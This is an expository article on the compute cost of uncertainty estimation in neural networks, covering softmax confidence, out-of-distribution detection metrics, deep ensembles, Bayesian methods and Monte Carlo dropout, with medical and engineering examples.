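# The compute cost of uncertainty estimation in AI models

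## What it means for a model to know its limits, and how the price is counted

Uncertainty estimation means estimating how far to trust a model's output. An image classifier, for example, can return a probability along with its label, so that a user can send the low-probability cases to a person. These estimates matter most on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the probability from an ordinary neural network can be badly misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it printed letters. The network could only answer with one of the ten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 92%. The average was 91% on random noise and 86% on real digits that the network misread.

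Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. Some train several networks and compare their answers. Others run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, or replace each of its weights with a probability distribution. Still others use held-out data to set warning thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. Users can also simply ask a language model how sure it is. The extra compute ranges from almost none to several times what the model itself needs, and specialists disagree about the benefits of using more.

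The digit problem could arise in practice with a medical classifier. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a network on 6,000 emergency-department photographs of hives, shingles and cellulitis. It correctly classified 96 of 100 photographs from another hospital. Its top probability, rounded to a whole percentage, was 100% for 84 of the 100 photographs, and one of those 84 answers was wrong. The researchers selected only test images that showed one of the three conditions. A patient with any other rash would still get one of the three labels, and the test didn't measure how high the probability would be.

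Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know", so that a doctor can call in a colleague or order another test. A self-driving car could use the same signal to hand control to redundant sensors. Uncertainty estimates also matter for learned reward models, which are networks trained on human judgments to score another AI system's behaviour. Training that system to score highly can lead it to behaviour far from the examples people judged, where a high score may be a mistake. An error bar on the score would help show where this has happened.

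### Unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or population than the training data. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes the input but not its correct label, as when a cat is drawn as a cartoon. Semantic shift introduces classes that the model has no label for, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. Both are common in medicine. The classifier in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) covers 26 skin conditions, including acne, psoriasis and melanoma, but its validation set also contains a long tail of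 others, such as canker sores and clubbed fingers. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray system whose designers expect that someone will eventually upload an X-ray of a limb by accident.

When no available label is valid, an alarm is the only useful output. Under covariate shift, where the label is still valid, the best outcome is usually a correct answer, and an alarm may only be a nuisance. Covariate shift can still cause harm, however. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared two network designs on detecting a collapsed lung, and their ranking reversed when the chest X-rays came from a different dataset. A hospital that chose between them by their scores on familiar data would have ended up with the worse design for the new data.

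A second distinction is the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is noisy no matter how many one takes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats until someone collects more cat pictures.

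Unfamiliarity and high epistemic uncertainty may not be the same thing, though several of the methods that need more compute treat them as equivalent. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the split between epistemic (reducible) and irreducible uncertainty depends on the choice of model and features. If two diseases look identical in a photograph, the uncertainty about which one is present is irreducible for a model that has only photographs, but becomes reducible once a blood test is available. Li and colleagues raise a deeper objection. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a model's uncertainty about how to tell them apart would shrink to nothing, but an airplane would still be unfamiliar to it.

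### The softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest is the maximum softmax probability, usually called the model's confidence. A classifier already calculates this value, so using it requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low value as a warning, as the baseline for any detector. The ranking can be useful even when the confidence values are inflated. Their digit classifier gave letters an average confidence of 92%, but it gave most real digits more than that, so a randomly chosen digit received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen letter about 85% of the time.

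This baseline is hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found no prevalent method that beat it across a range of realistic failures, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found none that beat it consistently across medical datasets. Any method that needs extra compute therefore competes with one that needs none. The baseline is still far from good, however. Li and colleagues tested the softmax probability and closely related scores on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images.

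A classifier can confidently mislabel an unfamiliar object, partly because its probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". Training also rewards only features that separate the known classes from one another. If an airplane happens to share the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the classifier will confidently label it a dog, however little it resembles one.

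*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a mathematical reason, for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If any input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits keep widening in proportion to the factor. Multiplying the input by a further five then turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into roughly 10, 5 and 0, which raises the confidence in the top class from 67% to 99.3%. Under a mild condition on the weights, the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Temperature scaling, a common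 correction that divides all the logits by a constant, only postpones this.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and a valid image cannot lie infinitely far away, but classifiers can still be overconfident on unfamiliar photographs. Hein and colleagues tested a classifier of ten kinds of objects and animals, whose confidence averaged 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Extra training on noise images lowered the house-number average to 26% but left the average on photographs of classrooms unchanged at about 74%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later design with an extra class that provably absorbs the probability far from the data. This solves the problem in the theorem, but it helps less with a rare skin disease,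 which may look very much like a common one.

### Three tasks and how to score them

People use confidence scores to flag unfamiliar inputs, to predict which answers are wrong (whatever the cause), and to state calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right.

The usual measure for flagging OOD inputs and predicting errors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where a positive case is an OOD input for flagging and a wrong answer for error prediction. AUROC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect separation. The usual measure for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy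 in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

A model can score well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every input. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC for predicting errors is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Conversely, halving every confidence value of a good error detector would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC.

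The emergency-department classifier had an ECE of only 0.02, but ECE is sensitive to how confidences are grouped, and Lee and colleagues chose the three groups after looking at the distribution. The classifier's confidence predicted its errors only moderately well. Sending every image below 80% confidence to a person would have caught two of the four mistakes and missed the other two, which had confidences of 97% and 100%. Neither the ECE nor the number of mistakes caught measures whether the classifier could flag a fourth disease.

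Flagging OOD inputs is also a different task from predicting errors. A network may correctly read an X-ray from a new hospital even though the input is OOD. Conversely, a photograph of a desk with a lamp on it may be familiar but hard to label, since either label would be correct. Li and colleagues found that softmax-type scores barely separated such multi-label ImageNet photographs from OOD ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. In the medical benchmark, methods with a record of better OOD detection or calibration did not necessarily predict errors any better. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found no pair of estimators on ImageNet that each tracked one source of uncertainty and ignored the other. A claim that a method works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

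### Why most alarms can be false

Unfamiliar inputs are often rare, which raises the share of alarms that are false, and AUROC does not reflect this. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs (1%) are OOD, and a detector flags 60% of these and 5% of the familiar inputs. It flags 60 OOD inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about 11% of its 555 alarms are real. It misses the other 40 OOD inputs.

In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the catch rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]. With 10% of inputs OOD, 57% of the same detector's alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real with 1% of inputs OOD, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6% while keeping the same catch rate.

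AUROC compares one random case from each group, so it doesn't depend on the groups' relative sizes. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also reflects how common positive cases are. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, recall is the share of positive cases caught, and AUPR summarises precision across all levels of recall. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends AUPR where OOD inputs are rare. The digit network misread 1.7% of its test digits, and its softmax score detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.97 but an AUPR of 0.48.

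A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold someone uses. The object classifier of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 at flagging house numbers, but it missed 78% of them when false alarms were held at 5%. If house numbers made up 1% of the inputs, about 4% of its alarms would be real, so the worked example is, if anything, optimistic about its detector.

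### The units of cost

Gillis and Trappenberg measure the compute most methods need in multiples of a single model, counting training runs and forward passes per query. A training run fits one network from start to finish. A forward pass sends one input through the network to get one output; for language models, which generate answers piece by piece, one complete sampled answer is a more convenient unit. Developers train a model once but run forward passes for every query, so for a heavily used system, a method that doubles the passes may end up using more compute than one that doubles the training. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched compute where possible, since much of the apparent advantage of training several networks comes with several times the training compute.

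Using more memory can partly reduce latency (the wait for an answer). Five networks running side by side on five chips can answer about as quickly as one, but they use five times the memory. If they run one after another on a single chip, they take about five times as long. That delay could rule out a method for a car that must process each camera frame before the next arrives, but it might not matter for a clinic that analyses its scans overnight.

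Labelled calibration data are examples with known answers that developers hold back from training and use to adjust a score or set a threshold. Using them takes little computing, but labelling them takes a good deal of expert time. In the emergency-department study, each label was a dermatologist's final diagnosis, and the researchers had to leave out patients who lacked one. A threshold set on one hospital's patients may not suit another's, so the second hospital may need new labels.

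Computing budgets leave out the time people spend reviewing alarms. If each of the 555 alarms in the example took a reviewer three minutes, the batch would take about 28 hours, with about 25 of those spent on ordinary inputs. A lower false-alarm rate would reduce that time, but cheaper chips would not. Kompa and colleagues describe a simple way to put review on the same scale as mistakes, with a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and some amount in between for abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or passes the case on.

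## The case for training several networks

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training examples about equally well. The resulting networks mostly agree on inputs like those examples, because they were all trained to produce the same labels, but nothing in the training forces them to agree on unfamiliar inputs. Supporters of ensembles therefore regard disagreement between separately trained networks as the best available sign that the training data did not determine the answer. A single network's confidence can't provide that sign, because the network could give a label 99% probability whether every other network trained on the same data would choose that label or half of them would choose a different one.

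The standard form of this idea is the deep ensemble, which averages and compares the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Gillis and Trappenberg call it the de facto gold standard, partly because ensembles degraded least under distribution shift in a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

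### The method step by step

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a recipe that needs few changes to ordinary training:

1. Choose a training objective that gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. The usual objective for classifiers already does this.
2. Create M copies of the network, each with its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
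3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples into a different order each time.
4. Run every copy on each new input and average the probabilities: p̄(class k) = [p_1(class k) + … + p_M(class k)] / M.

Older ensemble methods also gave each member its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety among the members.

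They also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done with a single network. As the ensemble grew, its averaged probabilities for letters became more spread out, and did so much faster than with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. MC dropout still gave some letters near-certain labels. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. Disagreement therefore reflects how well the training data determine an answer, and members may disagree very little about an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

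### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The averaged prediction alone cannot separate an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. The usual way to separate them relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −[p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K]

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have 50% each. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction divides exactly into two parts:

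H(p̄) = average of the members' own entropies + mutual information

The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the total entropy is the mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. It equals how much learning which member to believe would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average, so it is zero when all the members give identical probabilities. The following values are for two members that classify a photograph as a dog or a cat.

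| Probability of "dog", member A | Probability of "dog", member B | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Two networks that both give 50% have the same average prediction as one that gives 99% and one that gives 1%, but the two cases need different remedies. If both give 50%, the photograph may be too blurred, and a sharper one would help more than extra training data. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the networks have learned conflicting rules, and more labelled examples of that kind could resolve the conflict.

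Two members that both give 99% show little uncertainty, whether they are right or wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information can stay low when members make different but uncertain predictions. In the 60% and 40% pair, for example, the two members would choose different labels, yet almost all of their uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

### Why separate starts lead to different networks

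Making small random changes to one trained network would take much less compute than training five, but the resulting networks disagree less. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) offers an explanation. Training resembles walking downhill across a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the error on the training data. The landscape has many valleys with similarly low error, and the random starting point largely determines which one a network reaches. Dropout and random noise on the weights explore the surroundings of a single valley.

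To check this, the researchers trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from one training run mostly agreed on labels, while networks from separate runs disagreed much more. The researchers then made variants of a trained network using four methods that need little compute, including dropout. Variants that differed more from the original also tended to be less accurate. Separately trained networks combined accuracy and variety better, and their advantage grew on harder problems and with stronger networks.

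Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to these classifiers. Their measure, which is proportional to mutual information, was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for variants along random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for two kinds of Gaussian noise around one solution. The variants, which take less compute, produced between 9% and 40% of the disagreement that separate training did. High disagreement on unfamiliar images is useful only if disagreement is lower on familiar ones. On photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, the lead of independent runs widened as the damage grew.

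Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the deep ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that it is itself a good approximation to one. A Bayesian prediction for an input x averages over all possible weights w, and gives each setting a weight equal to its probability given the training data D:

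p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods average over a few settings of the weights instead. Two settings from the same valley of the loss give nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little to the average. A setting from a different valley adds more, so five separately trained networks may approximate the integral better than many samples taken around one network.

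Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small curve-fitting problem, where a slow sampling method could produce a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference did. Variational inference is a common Bayesian method, and here it fitted a simple distribution around one solution. It was extremely overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped. The experiment supports the theory better than it supports the usual practice, because it used 50 networks and the default is five. Wilson and Izmailov accept that methods built around one solution may be preferable at equal compute.

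### Ignorance that all the members share

Random starts are only one source of variation between networks. A different sample of training data would also have produced different networks, but the members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same sample. Jain and Bates (2025) compared the two sources in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* by training networks on randomly reweighted versions of each dataset. For a single task, they trained 25 networks from different random starts on each of 25 versions, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25, for a total of 650 networks.

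Variation from the data was 11% as large as variation from the random starts on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet and 37% on a set of news articles. On a skin-lesion dataset with only 900 training images, it was 66%. A deep ensemble therefore seems to capture most of the measured epistemic uncertainty when data are plentiful and noticeably less on a small medical dataset. The theory behind the comparison assumes that the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and labels, so it leaves out errors that every network of the same design would make.

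*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that an ensemble can underestimate its epistemic uncertainty, using synthetic data with almost no noise. The ensemble's members shared a systematic bias, so they agreed where they were wrong, and part of their error was counted as noise in the data. A classifier could fail in the same way on an image of an airplane that shares the features separating dogs from cats, because five networks trained on cats and dogs may all rely on those features.

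Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then tested whether the uncertainty estimates could pick out other body styles. On estate cars, a five-member ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for MC dropout and 0.72 for a Gaussian process, which relates uncertainty to distance from the training data in the network's internal features. On notchbacks, which are closer to fastbacks, all three methods were near chance, with the ensemble at 0.56.

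Even on the estate cars, the spread between the ensemble's members was only 11% higher than on fastbacks, while its pressure error was 35% higher. An engineer could use the spread to decide which designs to simulate in full, but would underestimate the errors if they read it as an error bar.

### What five networks cost

An ensemble of M networks takes M times the training compute and storage of a single network, and M forward passes per query. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) lists this as the main disadvantage of ensembles, and lists good practical results and no major constraints on the network's design as advantages. However, an ensemble doesn't always take the most compute per query. In the car study, the ensemble needed five evaluations per design and MC dropout used 20, although MC dropout needed one training run.

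For a small classifier, the extra computation and storage may hardly matter. Suppose a network for skin photographs takes two hours to train on one chip, fills 100 megabytes and processes a photograph in 10 milliseconds. Five such networks would take 10 hours to train on that chip, fill 500 megabytes and, run one after another, process a photograph in 50 milliseconds. A clinic would probably not notice the difference, and labelling the photographs would still cost far more than training the networks.

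Training several networks is harder to justify for a frontier language model, because a single training run may occupy a large share of the developer's chips for months, and five full runs would take five times the compute. On a fixed budget, each network would get a fifth of the compute and would probably be weaker, and critics argue that one larger model could provide much of the same benefit. Serving five models would also take five times the memory, and five times the compute for every answer. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each fills about 2 terabytes, so five would fill 10 terabytes of expensive chip memory.

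Developers can save most of the training compute by starting every member from the same pretrained model. For the news articles, Jain and Bates fine-tuned a small language model 25 times, with a new random output layer each time. The members then share any blind spots in the pretrained weights. Sharing more weights can remove most of the variety between members. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of BatchEnsemble, which differ only by small adjustments to common weights, behave almost like one model.

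Disagreement may be a weaker signal of uncertainty in larger networks, even without deliberate sharing. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that a large network can behave like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than the individual predictions that go into them, so two large networks may agree closely even on inputs where the smaller networks within them disagree. If this holds for frontier models, five full training runs could produce less disagreement than the results from small classifiers suggest.

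### Why five, and what a small ensemble misses

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 20.5% with two, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Adding the second network reduced the error rate by 1.7 percentage points, while adding the sixth through tenth reduced it by about 0.4 in total.

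The arithmetic of averaging explains this pattern for squared error. The expected squared error of an average of M networks is a + b/M, where a is the error that would remain with infinitely many networks and b comes from random variation between them. Averaging two networks removes half of b, five removes 80% and ten removes 90%. The ImageNet results fit this formula closely. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, was 0.317 with one network and 0.294 with two (all scores here are in thousandths). Solving for a and b gives 0.271 and 0.046, so the formula predicts 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten. The measured scores were 0.280 and 0.275.

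There is a good case for stopping at about five networks when the aim is better predictions on familiar images, but measuring disagreement on a single input may take more. Suppose half of all possible training runs would confidently label an image a dog and the other half a cat, so the true mutual information is 1 bit. Two networks would agree by chance half the time, and their estimate would average 0.5 bits. Five networks would average 0.83 bits, and ten would average 0.92.

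*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) explains why small ensembles underestimate mutual information. An average of a few predictions tends to be more lopsided than an average of many, so its entropy is too low. The average entropy of the individual members has no such bias, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is too low by the same amount. The leading part of this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of members. A standard correction, the jackknife, recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the bias. The correction is approximate, and it may fail when there are few members and their probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, as they are when members confidently disagree.

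If the shortfall were the same proportion on every input, it would not change their ranking, so it would not affect AUROC. But chance also affects the ranking. If 80% of possible runs would label an image a dog and 20% a cat, five members would all give the same label about a third of the time, and the image would then not be flagged as uncertain. For predictions of continuous quantities such as air pressure, Tangsali and colleagues put the standard error of a spread estimated from five members at about 35% under idealised assumptions, compared with 16% for 20 samples.

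*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes tests of ensembles of 2 to 50 members on tabular data, where the entropy-based measures stayed fairly stable as the ensemble size changed. On images, five-member ensembles also gave robust values, with some exceptions in very noisy settings, such as training on 1% of the data. However, the image values were averages over every possible group of five from ten networks, which evens out the chance variation that a user with only five networks would face.

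## The case for getting uncertainty from one network

Supporters of single-network methods argue that one training run already produces most of the information an ensemble provides. Training fixes some of a network's weights tightly and leaves others almost free to vary, so a method that measures this freedom can estimate how much the network's answers might have differed. Other methods use the trained network's internal features to measure how closely a new input resembles the training examples. Both approaches need one training run, plus one to a few dozen forward passes per query. The main objection is that most of these methods examine only weights near one solution, while separate training runs reach different solutions.

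### The Bayesian ideal

The Bayesian average over possible weights w depends on the posterior, p(w | D), which is the probability of each setting given the training data D. Bayes' rule defines it:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) describes which weights seem plausible before any data arrive, and usually favours values near zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. Dividing by p(D) makes the total probability equal one.

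Suppose there were only two possible settings, A and B, both equally plausible beforehand, and A gave the training labels twice the probability that B did. The posterior probabilities would be two-thirds for A and one-third for B. If A gave a new photograph a 99% probability of showing a dog and B gave it 1%, the Bayesian prediction would be about 66%. Ordinary training would keep only A and so predict a dog with 99% probability.

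A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights. The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for a large network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the centre and width of every Gaussian to bring the whole distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Storing two numbers per weight doubles the parameters, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method adds significant work in both training and prediction. To answer a query, the system draws S complete sets of weights, runs a forward pass with each and averages the results.

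### What a nearly exact answer costs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used a much slower method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), to find out how well the Bayesian ideal would perform (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding across a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. It gives the particle a random push, lets it slide a long way, and takes its new position as the next sample. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior.

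Each step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) requires a calculation over the whole training set. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, one sample took about 70,000 steps. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples, which took more than 60 million passes through the training data, and discarded the first 50 samples from each chain. They spread HMC runs over 512 of Google's TPU v3 chips. They recommend HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, not for practical use.

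The accuracies below are for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and for copies with added noise, blur and similar damage, averaged over all types and levels of damage.

| Method | Ordinary images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC was the most accurate on ordinary images but slightly worse than a single network on damaged ones, though with the strongest pixelation its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

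*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced this to weights that the training data never constrained. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero). The weights attached to those pixels multiply zero in every training image, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and HMC draws their values at random from the prior. If noise makes a corner pixel nonzero at test time, the random weights carry that noise into the rest of the network. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which shrinks the unused ones towards zero, so the network ignores the corner. The same problem arises whenever some combination of input values stays constant throughout the training data. A prior that holds the affected weights close to zero reduced the damage.

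This is a failure of accuracy under covariate shift, and it does not show that the posterior is bad at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Random weights that start to affect the output when an unfamiliar feature appears may even help with flagging, because they make the sampled networks' predictions differ. HMC took 60 million passes through the data and flagged OOD images only slightly better than the ensemble of 50. Its AUROC was 0.857 against 0.853 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and 0.881 against 0.853 on house numbers.

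A closer approximation to the posterior is therefore not always more useful. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds calibrated noise to ordinary training steps and saves the weights at intervals, reached 78.8% on damaged images. A refined version matched HMC's predictions more closely but reached only 76.4%. Langevin dynamics needs only one training run, but in the main image comparison that run took 10,000 passes through the data and produced 900 sets of weights, each of which needs its own forward pass.

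### Monte Carlo dropout step by step

MC dropout costs much less because it reuses a common training technique. Developers often switch off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed continuing to do this after training:

1. Train one network with dropout. At each training step, set every unit in the chosen layers to zero with a fixed probability, such as 10%.
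2. Leave dropout on when the network is in use, where ordinary practice would switch it off.
3. Run each new input through the network S times, with a fresh random selection of units each time.
4. Average the outputs to get the prediction, and use their spread, or their mutual information, as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The method needs one training run and one stored network, and it works on any model already trained with dropout. The S passes can run in parallel, so users need not wait longer, but the compute per query still grows S-fold. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, describes last-layer dropout as a common practice. Limiting dropout to the last layer removes most of the extra compute, because the earlier layers give the same result in every pass and need to run only once.

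Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the benefit with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and used them to predict values far beyond it. An ordinary network gave a confident but implausible value, and adding MC dropout left the value implausible but gave it a wide error bar. The width of the error bar depended on the network's design. For a network with a different type of unit, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

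### Is Monte Carlo dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani justified MC dropout mathematically. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so dropout defines a probability distribution over weight matrices. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, brings this distribution closer to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one stacks several in layers. On this view, MC dropout is a form of variational inference that developers had been using without knowing it.

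A simple example shows why others doubt this. Take a model with one weight w, which dropout removes 10% of the time and otherwise divides by 0.9 to keep the average unchanged. For an input of 1, the output has a standard deviation of w/3, whether the model learned w from ten examples or ten million, whereas a posterior would narrow with more examples. With a fixed dropout rate, the spread therefore partly reflects a setting chosen in advance. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) cites earlier findings that such settings need calibrating to produce good estimates.

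Supporters can reply that the dropout rate should be learned during training. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes the method's poorer calibration, compared with ensembles, largely to the dropout rate, and describes a variant that learns the rate along with the weights. A learned rate can fall as data accumulate, which answers the objection in the one-weight example. But learning the rate does not guarantee that the spread will be larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, as it must be to serve as a warning.

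*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network by fitting a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the training range. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network both gave wider error bars in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the error bars from MC dropout had about the same width everywhere. The result was similar on a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the training data, where the dropout network made large errors without any increase in its uncertainty.

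When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the error bars widened in the gap, but this requires training several networks, as an ensemble does. They tested only networks with two hidden layers and a fixed dropout rate of 15%, and they call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method.

Larger tests suggest that the spread is not always flat. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict Californian house prices, leaving examples with extreme values of two important features out of the training data. When the test set included those extremes, the average epistemic uncertainty from MC dropout rose from 0.013 to 0.176.

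*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise on images. The mutual information from four dropout passes was more than five times as high on house numbers as on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. But the averaged confidence flagged house numbers no better than a single network did, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.893, while an ensemble of four reached 0.924. MC dropout improved calibration on badly damaged photographs, reducing the ECE from 0.32 to 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the ensemble. The test used few passes and, as is common, switched dropout on only after training, so it may understate what MC dropout can do with more passes and dropout during training.

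### How many passes are enough

With few passes, the estimated spread is itself uncertain. Tangsali and colleagues give a rule for S independent samples from a bell curve:

relative error of the spread ≈ 1 / √(2(S − 1))

This gives their figures of 35% for five ensemble members and 16% for 20 dropout passes. If the true spread were 10 units, an estimate from five samples would typically fall between about 6.5 and 13.5, and one from 20 samples between about 8.4 and 11.6. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples. These theoretical figures assume independent draws from a bell curve, and the outputs of real networks may not behave that way.

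The effect also appeared in one simulation of air flowing around a wing section. The rank correlation between the map of estimated uncertainty and the map of actual errors, which would be 1 if both put every location in the same order, was 0.57 with five passes, 0.62 with ten, 0.65 with 20 and 0.66 with 40. Going from 20 passes to 40 doubled the compute per query and hardly improved the uncertainty map.

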